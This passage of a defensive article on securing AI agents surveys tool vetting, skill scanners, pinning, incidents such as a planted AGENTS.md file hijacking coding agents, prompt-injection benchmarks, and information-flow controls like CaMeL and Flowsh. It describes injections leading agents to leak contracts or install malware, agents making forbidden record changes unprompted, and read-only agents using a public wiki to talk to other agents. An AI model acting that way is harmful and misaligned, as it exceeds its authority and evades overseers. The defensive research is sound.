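They also reported five weaknesses to four organisations, which rejected all five reports. The maintainers of the MCP development kit replied that the host should review tool calls. LangChain said its library is meant to pass on information exactly as the server provides it. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes tool servers as trusted, and deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, expects users to vet a tool server as they would any other outside service. Each answer is reasonable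 for that one product, but together they leave the vetting to whoever deploys the agent.

### The admission procedure

An admission procedure determines which components an agent may load, and in which versions. It usually has seven steps, and each protects some of the four conditions:

| Step | Conditions it protects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Approved registry | Right identity | An approved tool that later turns harmful |
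| Publisher signature | Right identity, unaltered code | An attacker who controls the publisher's account or key |
| Bill of materials | Unaltered code | Anything the agent fetches outside the list |
| Review of code and descriptions | Truthful description, bounded authority | Behaviour that appears only in special circumstances |
| Pinning of code and descriptions | Unaltered code, truthful description | Harm already present in the approved version |
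| Alerts on change | Unaltered code, truthful description | New code on a remote server whose description stays the same |
| Renewed approval | All four, for the new version | Whatever the first review would also have missed |

**Approved registries.** The organisation keeps its own list of permitted components, and the harness refuses everything else. If an agent invents a package name, it gets an error, even if an attacker has registered that name. Bishop Fox, a security company, recommends keeping an internal registry and treating packages from community marketplaces as untrusted until someone reviews them. Microsoft advises approving tools individually, because a server added for one function may offer several others. It also recommends naming an owner for every outside server.

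**Signatures.** A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the key approved exactly this file, but not that the file is safe or that the signer was the publisher, since credentials can be stolen. *Tags move, so lock what your build pipeline runs* (Heaton, 2026) describes how an attacker took over a popular build component in March 2025, probably with a token stolen from one of the project's bots, and redirected every existing version label to malicious code.

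**Bills of materials.** A software bill of materials lists every component inside a product, including the indirect ones. Its main use is checking quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects you. For example, attackers published malicious versions of 18 common JavaScript packages that, according to Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP*, were indirect dependencies of the official MCP TypeScript kit. Few people running a tool server would have recognised the packages' names.

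A complete bill of materials for an agent would need to include tool descriptions, skills and instruction files as well as packages. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, released a machine-readable format for agent bills of materials. The harness would have to add an entry for anything the agent picks up during a task, as soon as it does so.

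A reviewer reads a component's code and description and checks that they match. The reviewer also notes what access the component asks for and whether its job requires it. Docker, which runs a catalogue of tool servers, has two coding agents (Claude Code and OpenAI Codex) examine the changes in each update. The agents write a report and attach a risk label, and a person makes the final decision. Docker recognises that an attacker could hide instructions to these agents in the untrusted code they read.

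**Pinning.** The team fixes each component to the approved version. Shaikh and Montaruli propose storing a hash of each tool's description and schema at approval and comparing it whenever the server lists its tools. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text, and it changes whenever the text does. All twelve of their set-ups requested the tool list at most once per session, so the comparison would take almost no time. The harness has to keep the hashes between sessions, or it will treat the server's tools as new each time and accept them even if they have changed.

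**Alerts and renewed approval.** Microsoft gives an example in which a changed tool description is used to attack a finance team's agent. The team approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. A developer later updates the tool's description, adding an instruction to include unpaid invoices in each request. The tool's name and the summary shown to users stay the same, and nothing triggers a second approval. Every action the agent takes is within its normal permissions. Microsoft recommends reviewing changes to tool descriptions as carefully as changes to the agent's own standing instructions.

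*MCP04:2025*, from the software security organisation OWASP, lists other changes to watch for, including new dependencies, altered settings and calls to unfamiliar domains. An alert works best if the harness also blocks the component until someone approves the change, because an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reads the alert.

The procedure is weakest on bounded authority. A reviewer can write down what a tool should be able to reach, but something else has to enforce that limit while the agent runs. Yang and colleagues add that you cannot tell from approved lists and signed bills of materials why an agent is using a tool. A manipulated agent can delete the wrong files with a genuine, correctly signed file manager. Chu generalizes the argument with a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent system cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. Many real attacks leave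 traces in several layers, so the theorem does not cover them, but it is still a good reason not to expect vetting to catch misuse.

### How well scanners detect malicious skills

The hub SkillsMP alone indexes more than four million skill files, too many to review by hand, so hubs rely on scanners. Some match the files against fixed rules. Others use a language model to judge the contents or send an agent to read the package.

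The most detailed test so far comes from Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*. They ran four scanners that hubs use and two that community developers maintain on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven datasets. They also rechecked the labels of the skills that came from public hubs. For scanners that need a language model, the table gives the result with whichever of three models had the best overall score:

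| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | Rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| skillscan-security | Rules | 14.9% | 50.4% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules | 63.9% | 12.0% |
| skill-scanner (Cisco) | Rules and Qwen3.6 | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Rules | 48.0% | 17.3% |
| skillspector (NVIDIA) | Rules and GPT-5.4 | 5.8% | 22.2% |
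| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | Agent with GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 8.5% |
| skill-vetter | Agent with Qwen3.6 | 7.0% | 6.3% |

Language models clearly help with vetting, though a more expensive model may not help more. skill-vetter cost about $0.51 per skill and flagged 30.8% of harmless skills with GPT-5.4, compared with about $0.001 and 6.3% with Qwen3.6.

Even the best of these results would mean too many false alarms at the scale of a hub. An earlier study that Yang, Ying and colleagues cite confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At its test error rates, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would catch about 146 of those and flag around 6,200 harmless skills, or about 42 false alarms for each malicious skill caught. The true ratio might be lower, because the test included harmless skills that look suspicious. But scanners already in use raise many alarms. On ClawHub, skillspector advises against installing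 45.8% of the skills it has analysed.

The false alarms occur mostly because scanners judge an action without considering its purpose. In 36% of the findings the researchers examined, the scanner flagged a skill for using credentials or local data, and nearly half of those cases were routine interactions with a service. One scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its access key to the company that had issued it.

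Skill-vetter found the harmful content and then dismissed it in 151 of its 177 misses, as did AI-Infra-Guard in 324 of its 412. A common reason was that the package contained only instructions and no executable code. An agent may carry out those instructions, so a reason that would be sensible for ordinary software doesn't hold here.

Yang, Ying and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's prompt to address these errors and tested it on skills they had not used before. With GPT-5.4, false alarms on one set fell from an average of 66 to 9 out of 150, and misses also fell. On a benchmark they had not used in their analysis, the rewritten version still missed 32 to 114 of 154 malicious skills, depending on the model.

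The verdicts also vary between runs. When the researchers ran each scanner three times with Qwen3.6 on one set of skills from public hubs, AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict on 64.3% of them, and skill-scanner, the most consistent, did so on 16.3%. A team could run a scanner several times and have a person review any skill with mixed verdicts.

Other studies have tested the same products and reached very different figures. Cisco's scanner also appears in *MalSkillBench* (2026), *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) and *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026):

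| Study | Language model | Malicious skills detected | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MaliciousSkillBench* | No | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | No | 36.1% | 12.0% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | No | 91% | 55% |
| *MalSkillBench* | Yes | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | Yes (Qwen3.6) | 95.1% | 17.8% |
| *The Devil Wears Markdown* | Yes | 85% | 67% |

Part of the difference comes from the threshold. *The Devil Wears Markdown* counted a skill as malicious if the default scanner raised any alert, whereas Yang, Ying and colleagues required a high-severity alert. The rest is probably due to the samples. *MaliciousSkillBench* tested scanners on skills from sources it had kept separate, and no scanner combined high detection with few false alarms. In *MalSkillBench*, the ranking of scanners on real malicious skills was almost the reverse of their ranking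 on the whole benchmark, which is mostly synthetic. A vendor's detection rate is therefore a poor guide by itself, and a buyer should test the scanner on skills their own staff use.

Scanners for tool descriptions have the same limits. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote one that looks for instruction-like phrases, encoded content and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%). Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions with legitimate instructions to use a different tool. The scanner missed some attacks because they arrived in a tool's results, not its description.

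Running a skill can reveal things that reading it does not. *SkillSentry* (2026) runs each skill in a test environment and checks whether a suspicious effect disappears when the skill is off, and whether the advertised task needs that effect. The paper reports that it detected nearly all harmful skills and rarely rejected a harmless one, while scanners that use language models or agents flagged 43% to 54% of harmless skills on one of the same benchmarks. These checks directly address the main cause of false alarms. SkillSentry would probably still miss a skill that misbehaves only under conditions the test doesn't reproduce.

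A skill that is harmless in itself can also tell the agent to download a malicious one. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) notes this possibility and reports finding 82 skills in public marketplaces that concealed a malicious purpose behind useful functions. A scanner that examines one package at a time cannot detect a malicious second skill unless it follows the download.

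### Why a pinned server can still change

James Lagermann of the security company Corelight found that pinning a reviewed tool server to an exact version may not stop its dependencies from changing. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes a server in Corelight's lab that ran with 15 different sets of dependencies over five weeks, although nobody had touched its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP development kit.

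The configuration named one exact release of the server. That release listed the packages it needed, and such lists usually allow a range of versions so that users get bug fixes automatically. The project had also published a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package the server depends on. But the launcher, a program that downloads and starts the server in one step, ignored the lock file and used the looser list. Whenever it rebuilt the server's environment, it fetched whatever versions of about 60 packages the public registry offered that day.

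The coding assistant on that machine started one server 162 times in a week. Most starts reused a stored copy, but the launcher had still built the same release 19 times, about once every couple of days. A hijacked package may be available for only minutes or hours before someone removes it, and each rebuild is another chance to install it during that time.

A rough calculation gives a sense of the effect. Let $q$ be the probability that the current version of a given package is malicious at a given moment, $n$ the number of packages, and $b$ the number of rebuilds. The probability of installing at least one malicious version is

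$$P = 1-(1-q)^{nb}$$

With 60 packages and an invented value of one in a million for $q$, $P$ is about 1.1% at 180 rebuilds a year and 0.006% with a single installation. The formula assumes that packages fail independently. That isn't true of campaigns that hit many at once, but the comparison between rebuilding and installing once would look similar. On Corelight's machine, a malicious package would have run with the user's credentials, and the servers there connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall.

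Corelight examined 35 tool servers, from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab, and found that the recommended installation for 23 of them would fetch packages from a public registry at every launch, installation or image build. Build systems have the same weakness. Heaton explains that when developers pinned a build component to an exact commit, meaning one recorded state of the code, they fixed only that component, and anything it called by a version label could still change. GitHub's lock files, which became generally available in October 2026, record the exact commit behind every component a build uses.

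A complete lock therefore has to cover several things:

- every package beneath the server, at every level, by hash as well as version number;
- the launcher's behaviour, so that it installs from the lock file and does not look for updates;
- the text that the model reads, including tool descriptions, schemas, skills and instruction files;
- a check that the files that arrived match the approved ones.

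Four major coding agents lacked the last item. AIR Security's September 2026 disclosure, *Plugin4Shell*, showed that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not hold plugins to their pinned versions. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, explains that the agents requested the approved commit but never verified that the code they received was that commit. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute other code, without the user clicking anything if automatic updates were on.

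The marketplaces could not fix this because they had recorded the right versions, so users had to update the agents. On 21 September, *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) listed Claude Code 2.1.179 and Codex 0.146.0 as the first safe versions. Copilot had no fix then, and Gemini CLI, which Google has discontinued, will not get one.

A lock on the user's machine also can't cover a remote server that someone else runs. The deployer can pin the server's description and schema, but the operator can replace the code behind them at any time. The deployer has to rely on the operator, and the remaining protection is to limit what the server receives.

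Corelight tested more complete pinning on five servers. It pinned each server to a commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, started it directly and turned off update checks. Over two weeks, the assistants started the servers 457 times, and the installed packages matched the original list every time.

Frozen code also misses security fixes. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some of those packages affected security. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for known flaws every night and updates an affected one the next morning. A team that can't keep up that pace has to weigh the risk of a malicious new version against the risk of a known flaw in an old one. It can reduce both risks by reviewing urgent fixes faster and delaying routine updates for a few days, during which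 someone may notice a bad one.

### Three incidents

**The Postmark package.** A package that connected agents to the email service Postmark began secretly copying users' emails to an outside server. Its history had been clean until then, so Bishop Fox uses it as a warning against trusting a package's past. The security company Koi Security described the attack in a blog post. Its chief technology officer, Idan Dardikman, quoted by ReversingLabs, said that tool servers like this one appear in no inventory, skip the usual vendor review and bypass email gateways. A company's existing controls would therefore have been unlikely to detect the copying.

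Pinning would have kept users on a clean version, and a review before the update could have found the new recipient. A signature check would probably not have helped, since the harmful code arrived as an ordinary update to the same package.

**The Claude Code extension.** On 29 October 2026, a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that the tampering affected the Windows and macOS builds of two versions, which Cursor identified in a notice to users. An Anthropic employee said that the copies on the company's own channels were unaffected.

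If Cursor or the user's editor had checked the extension against a signature from Anthropic, the altered copy should have failed, unless the attacker also had the signing key. A company that waits even a day before approving routine updates would have avoided the bad versions.

On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding an instruction file in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents load such files from the folder where they start. This one resembled ordinary engineering guidelines but told the agent to install a malicious package. Forever Security's monitoring blocked the installation before any code ran. The company could not determine how the file got into the folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*).

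Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts in Forever Security's own tests, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*. About half of the company's customers had started a coding agent in the Downloads folder, where browsers save files by default, and Claude Code alone had run more than 1,300 sessions there.

An approved registry would have stopped the installation, because reviewers would have rejected a package already known to be malicious. But nobody had chosen to install the instruction file, so a review that starts when someone requests a component would have missed it. The harness therefore has to reject any instruction file unless it comes from an approved folder or matches an approved hash.

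## Limits enforced outside the model

Vetting determines which components an agent loads, but the agent still reads unvetted email and web pages, and its model may follow instructions it finds there. The deployer therefore has to decide what the agent may do, and whether to enforce those limits in software or rely on the model to respect them.

### How far training and prompts help

Developers train models to ignore instructions in untrusted text, and this training works on older tests. AgentDojo, a widely used prompt-injection benchmark, relies on a fixed set of attack templates. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) excludes AgentDojo from its evaluation because frontier models resisted those templates without any added defence.

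People who adapt their attacks still get through. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%) and highest against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%), and a model's capability only weakly predicted its resistance.

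Attack success rates also vary a lot with the task. In one set of legal scenarios, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) found that indirect injection succeeded 9.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 58.1% against GPT-5.4 and 66.2% against GPT-5.2. Swapping the recipient of a confidential email worked up to 88.2% of the time. *INFUSE* (2026) found an average success rate of 19.6% across 19 models. It also shows that a model can resist most attacks and still fail more of its tasks. Only 8.4% of attacks succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5, but its task success fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present.

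An attacker can usually try more than once, and repeated attempts can make success much more likely. According to VentureBeat, the system card, or safety document, for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. If attempts were independent, an attack that worked only 0.5% of the time would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts. Real attempts are less independent, since 200 independent attempts at 17.8% would almost certainly include a success.

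Prompts can help, for instance by restating the user's task after the untrusted text. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that this, like labels and delimiters, gives no firm guarantee. A prompt can also make attacks more likely to succeed. When Kravchenko's team tested GPT-5.6 Luna under one security policy, attacks succeeded 0% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 25% of the time with one that encouraged the agent to follow instructions embedded in what it read.

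Agents also break rules when no one is attacking them. *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) ran five Qwen models through simulated customer-service conversations. Without a guardrail, the agents made at least 33 forbidden changes to records in 28 of 1,390 conversations. These were refunds, cancellations and account changes. The rate is low, but a company that handles thousands of conversations a day would see many such violations.

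### Setting the limits

A deployer usually starts with credentials. Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own identity, separate from any person's, and attaching access conditions to it. In its finance team example, the agent queried the database with the analyst's permissions, so a hidden instruction could make the agent access anything the analyst could. If the travel agent has its own account, the security team can give it the employee's calendar without the personnel files, and can revoke its access without locking the employee out. However, someone must create, renew and eventually delete the extra account, and separate credentials don't prevent misuse of the access the agent keeps.

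The next step is to limit that access to what the task needs. Progent, a system described in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), uses ordinary code to check every call against rules about which tools an agent may use and with which parameters. The travel agent might be allowed to pay only listed airlines, and only up to €800. The rules can become stricter during a task, but loosening them needs approval. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%. Task success fell from 79.4% to 76.3% without attacks, but rose from 54.0% to 61.3% under attack.

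GPT-4o is an old model, and those attacks are fixed templates that newer models resist. Progent also did little to prevent mistakes the agent makes without being attacked. When Sankar and colleagues tried it on their customer-service tasks, a forbidden action took effect in 2.6% of conversations with Progent and 2.0% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of these actions came too early, such as changing a phone line before identifying the customer, or were wrong for the current state of the account. Rules about the order of actions or the state of an account are not easily expressed as a list of permitted tools and parameters.

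Read-only access is a good default for an agent whose job is to answer questions. Sankar's team let agents in seven domains of the DTap benchmark read a customer's records and public data but change nothing. The success rate of direct attacks, in which the request itself was malicious, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Telecom tasks rarely required changes, and success there stayed at 75%. In travel, finance and law, success fell to zero because agents couldn't make the changes that tasks required, such as bookings.

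Reading can also leak data, because a web address can carry information to the server that receives the request. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI agents that were only allowed to read the web wrote to a public wiki and used it to communicate with other agents.

An agent that runs code needs a sandbox. The sandbox exposes only chosen folders, some of them read-only, removes stored passwords from the program's environment, and stops every process when the command ends. Kim and colleagues compared three levels of strictness using GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 office tasks and 89 command-line tasks, running each task three times. They also ran 19 attacks, assuming the worst case, in which the attacker controlled everything the model produced once malicious text reached it. No one was available to approve actions.

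| Sandbox | Attacks that succeeded | Office tasks completed | Command-line tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (allows everything) | 100% | 94.1% | 77.9% |
| Standard (protects important settings files, allows common sites) | 7.7% | 76.5% | 64.8% |
| Strict (read-only files, package registries only) | 0% | 47.1% | 2.2% |

The standard sandbox combined two of Claude Code's own profiles. Only one attack got past it, in three runs, and that attack wrote to a code editor's settings file. The strict sandbox stopped every attack, but it also prevented the agent from saving files, which makes almost all programming work impossible.

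Network restrictions caused most of the standard sandbox's failures on office tasks. A deployer normally sends all of the agent's traffic through a proxy, a checkpoint outside the sandbox, and lists the sites the agent may contact. But contacting the same site can be safe or unsafe depending on what the agent has read. For example, an agent can safely look up a hotel's address on its website, but shouldn't send that website a request containing a client list. A fixed list of sites has to allow both requests or block both.

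Human approval is for actions that the task may require but nobody can undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. Microsoft suggests it for access to financial data, sharing outside the company and account changes. Approving actions takes people's time, and they become less attentive if the agent asks too often.

### The confused deputy

These limits control what an agent can do but don't establish whose wishes it is carrying out. In the confused deputy problem, a component is led to use its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

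Suppose an employee asks an email agent to summarise this week's messages about a contract. One message comes from an outsider and contains a hidden instruction to forward the draft contract to an address outside the company. The agent obeys. A permission system might check the following:

1. May this agent read the employee's mailbox? Yes, it has to in order to write the summary.
2. May it open the draft contract? Yes, the employee can open it and has shared it with the agent.
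3. May it send email to outside addresses? Yes, the employee writes to clients every day.

Each permission check gives the correct answer, but the contract still leaks. The outsider could not have opened the file themselves, so they used an agent that could. Removing the agent's permission to send email would prevent the leak, but it would also block the emails the employee wants sent. Chu describes the general pattern as harm caused by a combination of authorised actions, none of which is at fault on its own.

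Peters-Gill's team built a working example with three agents: one that read a database of job applicants, one that sent notifications, and one that coordinated the other two. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the database led the notification agent to also email the summary to an outside address. That agent was meant to have email access, so sending the email didn't violate its permissions.

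To catch this, a check has to know where the request came from as well as which action the agent proposes.

### Information-flow control

Information-flow control tracks where data came from and who may see it, and uses that record to decide which actions to allow. It has three steps.

**Label.** The harness attaches two labels to each item that enters the agent's context. One marks the source as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read the item. In the email example, the employee's request is trusted, the outsider's message is untrusted, and only the employee and the legal team may read the contract.

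**Carry the labels forward.** Anything the agent produces from several items gets the most restrictive combination of their labels. If $t$ is the trust level and $R$ the set of permitted readers, combining two items gives

$$(t_1, R_1) \sqcup (t_2, R_2) = (\min(t_1, t_2),\; R_1 \cap R_2)$$

where untrusted ranks below trusted. The harness can't see which parts of the context influenced the model, so it assumes that all of them did. After the agent has read the outsider's message and the contract, everything it writes carries a taint label, and only the employee and the legal team may read it.

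Before each sensitive action, the harness checks a policy that specifies which labels the action accepts. Kim and colleagues let the agent send a message if either everything it has read is trusted or the recipient is allowed to read all of it. Forwarding the contract fails both conditions, so the harness blocks the message even though the agent has permission to send email. If the agent had read nothing untrusted, the harness would allow the same message, on the assumption that the employee wanted it sent.

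These limits don't depend on recognising malicious text, so an attacker can't get past them by rewording the attack. But the first alternative lets through the model's own mistakes, since an agent that has read only trusted documents can still send one to the wrong person. Removing that alternative stops such mistakes from getting through unapproved, but it leads to more requests for approval.

### CaMeL and its limits

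The idea is decades old in computer security. Much of the work applying it to agents starts from CaMeL, a 2025 design that builds on a two-model pattern the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but has no access to tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the extracted values with their labels.

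An instruction hidden in an email can therefore corrupt a value but can't add a step to the plan. Willison's pattern alone would still allow a tool call with a corrupted value, such as an attacker's address in the recipient field. CaMeL addresses this by checking every value's labels before each call. It solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, according to *Where Agent Defenses Fail*.

Some models can't reliably write the whole program in advance. *MetaPermit* (2026) ran CaMeL with MiniMax-M2.7 and found 5,581 cases in which the attack failed but the user's task went unfinished. In 4,706 of them, the agent made at most two tool calls. It usually retrieved the information and stopped before using it.

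The tracking can also have gaps. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL doesn't label a value that a program would have changed if a secret condition had been true. Suppose a program sets a note to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if the secret condition holds. If the note still says "no", anyone who reads it learns that the condition is false, even though the note isn't labelled as depending on the secret.

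In Peters-Gill's job-applicant example, all three agents were running CaMeL. The coordinator treated the database text as untrusted, but the taint label was lost when it included the text in its request to the notification agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its user. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In a broader test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels. Protecting each agent individually was therefore nearly enough in this test, but it offered no guarantee.

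### Extending the labels to a command line

CaMeL works best when each tool has a known effect, such as sending an email. Many agents also use a shell, a text interface where one command can start any program, and the harness can't reliably predict what a command will do. In November 2026, Kim's team published Flowsh, a successor for this case that monitors what a command does while it runs.

Flowsh starts each command in a sandbox with the labels of the agent's current context. A monitor in the operating system records every file the command opens, a proxy records every server it contacts, and Flowsh adds the labels of those files and servers to the command's own. The proxy checks each network request before it leaves, because nobody can recall data once a server has received it. Flowsh holds file changes in a separate layer until the command finishes, then checks them and either applies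 them or asks the user. It also stores the labels with the files, so a document the agent downloaded as untrusted is still untrusted days later.

In the same tests as the three sandboxes, Flowsh blocked all 40 attack runs without human help. It completed 58.8% of office tasks and 61.8% of command-line tasks, more than any other defence that stopped every attack. With a person available to approve actions, Flowsh completed 88.2% of office tasks and 67.8% of command-line tasks. The lax sandbox, also with an approver, completed 96.1% and 77.5%.

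Nearly all of the loss on office tasks came from tasks that needed both untrusted and confidential data. Flowsh completed all 24 runs that did not combine the two, with no approvals. Of the 27 runs that did, it completed 6 on its own and 21 with an approver. Tasks that combine the two give an attacker both a way in and something to steal, so the interruptions mostly come where they should. However, the test was small, and the researchers wrote the tasks themselves.

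Tasks also took 17% to 34% longer with Flowsh and used up to 55% more tokens. Flowsh stopped programs that need to keep running in the background, such as a test server, which alone caused 21 failures.

The guarantee depends on the labels being correct. In these tests, package registries counted as trusted, so an agent that chose a malicious package without having read anything untrusted would get no taint label from it. Flowsh could then let the package change protected files or send data out, so the deployer still has to vet packages.

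### When everything ends up labelled

Labels accumulate, a problem researchers call label creep. After the travel agent reads one hotel review, everything it does for the rest of the session is tainted, even if it has nothing to do with the review. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated systems of different sizes and layouts and found that the layout strongly affects how much useful work the labels block. No layout fully prevented labels from blocking useful work, so a system also needs a safe way to remove them.

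One approach estimates which inputs influenced an action and drops the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) does this by examining the model, and an integrity policy that used its estimates still stopped all 34 attack calls in a test. But estimates can be wrong, and Sightline dropped the labels of a small share of the attack-related inputs. A deployer who uses it gives up some of the certainty that information-flow control was chosen to provide.

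Kravchenko's system, APPA, instead has the agent read an untrusted page through a temporary, isolated copy of itself. The copy can return only values in a format fixed beforehand, such as a whole number or one choice from a list, and the harness then discards the copy. A hidden instruction can't fit into a whole number, but it can still make the copy return a false number, so the deployer has to decide whether to trust the value. A manipulated hotel price might be tolerable, but a manipulated bank account number would not be.

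When APPA blocks a call, it also tells the agent which steps could make the call acceptable. Kravchenko and colleagues recorded no successful attacks in 1,320 runs, with task success between 64.2% and 91% depending on the model and benchmark. Those runs repeat just 44 task designs, so they are weaker evidence about new attacks than 1,320 distinct tasks would be. The evidence that the suggested steps help is clearer. On simulated corporate work, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 88% of tasks with the full system, 56.5% without the temporary copies and 35.0% without the suggested steps.

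### Turning a written policy into checked rules

Information-flow control checks only whether a call's data may go where the call would send it. Company policies contain many other conditions. A travel policy might let an agent cancel a booking only if the booking belongs to the employee, the agent has looked at its terms, and the employee has confirmed the cancellation. Sankar's team built LeanGuard to enforce such rules.

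A language model first drafts the rules from the written policy in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. People then review and correct the draft, and the rules stay fixed while the agent runs. For three customer-service policies the result was 45 rules in 583 lines. Each rule is a permit, which authorises a type of action, a requirement, which adds a condition, or a forbid, which blocks an action outright. LeanGuard decides on each call as follows:

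$$\text{allow} \iff \bigvee_{p} p \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{r} r \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{f} \neg f \;\wedge\; \text{no errors}$$

LeanGuard allows a tool call only if at least one permit applies, every applicable requirement holds, no forbid applies, and it evaluates all of these rules without an error. The last condition prevents a common bug. If a rule requires that the customer not be on the blocked list and the list fails to load, a program that ignores the error finds no match and allows the call.

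A rule can require that something happened earlier, such as the agent looking up a booking. LeanGuard takes such facts from the company's database and its own log, so a message claiming that the customer has already agreed has no effect on the check.

Sankar and colleagues separate five kinds of violation. The counts below are for calls that LeanGuard stopped in the customer-service tests, and one call can fall under several headings:

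| Violation | Example | Calls stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid invocation | The agent calls a tool it doesn't have or leaves out a parameter | 551 |
| State incompatibility | It cancels a flight that has already departed | 157 |
| Temporal incompatibility | It cancels a flight before looking up the details | 411 |
| Authorization failure | It changes another customer's booking or acts without confirmation | 572 |
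| Policy prohibition | It cancels a non-refundable ticket, even with the customer's approval | 313 |

No forbidden call went through, but that follows from LeanGuard's design, so its effect on task success is more informative. Average success was 72.7% without LeanGuard and 68.9% when it only refused calls. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, success was 70.9%, and the remaining difference could be chance. The loss was concentrated in retail tasks, where success fell by 7.9 points even with the hints.

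For some refused calls, LeanGuard can also search for a similar call and prove that the policy allows it. It found one for 88 of 252 calls with a wrong parameter value, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections sent a refund to the original payment method. The team ran this search after the tests, so the agents never received the corrections, and the effect on task success is unknown.

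### Calls with unknown effects

LeanGuard can apply a rule about payments only to calls identified as payments. The team therefore wrote a contract for each of the 199 DTap tools, describing what the tool reads and changes. LeanGuard blocks calls whose effects no contract can determine, such as a general shell command, which might list a folder or delete it, or a stock order with no price, which could cost any amount. Allowing even one general shell command would make the guarantee worthless, because the agent could use it to do everything the other rules forbid.

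On DTap, LeanGuard stopped 5,792 calls because it could not evaluate them, and almost half were shell commands. This affected useful work less than the number suggests. Agents completed 1,918 legitimate tasks only without LeanGuard, and a call it could not evaluate was the first cause of failure in at most 103 of them. Far more failed because the test gave the agents read-only access, or because a set-up problem prevented them from registering patients. An agent that works mainly through a shell would be affected much more. For that agent, it is more practical to run each command and then check its effects, as Flowsh does, and a deployer could use LeanGuard for the other tools.

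### Proofs and incomplete policies

LeanGuard's central proof shows that the program's decisions always match the formal meaning of its rules, but not that the rules match what the company wanted. The reviewers may have misread the policy or forgotten part of it, and some instructions, such as being tactful with a bereaved customer, don't translate into rules at all.

If a policy lacks a permit it needs, LeanGuard blocks a legitimate call and someone soon complains. A missing requirement is more dangerous because it allows a harmful call, perhaps without anyone noticing. The customer-service policies were vulnerable to this second error because each had a single broad permit for all of the agent's tools and relied on requirements to restrict them. The DTap rules were safer because they demanded a specific grant for every effect, so an omission usually led to a refusal.

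A model acting as judge still found policy violations in 6.5% of conversations with LeanGuard and hints, compared with 9.7% without any guardrail. The team's audit showed that some of these were the judge's mistakes, while others involved requirements missing from the formal rules or false records of a customer's confirmation. In the 289 attacks that succeeded on DTap despite LeanGuard, it never allowed a call that changed anything. The harm came from what the agent told people, such as a manipulated diagnosis or a false bill amount, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

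The proof is still useful because it removes the checker as a source of error and lets reviewers concentrate on the rules. Lean can also prove general statements about a policy. For DTap, the team proved that every permitted call has a valid grant for each of its effects, which would be hard to confirm by testing. But the benchmark results come from enforcing the rules, and an ordinary program that applied the same rules correctly would have scored the same. A company with an incomplete policy would probably benefit more from spending a week finding missing requirements than from a proof about the ones it has.

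### Approvals that people still read

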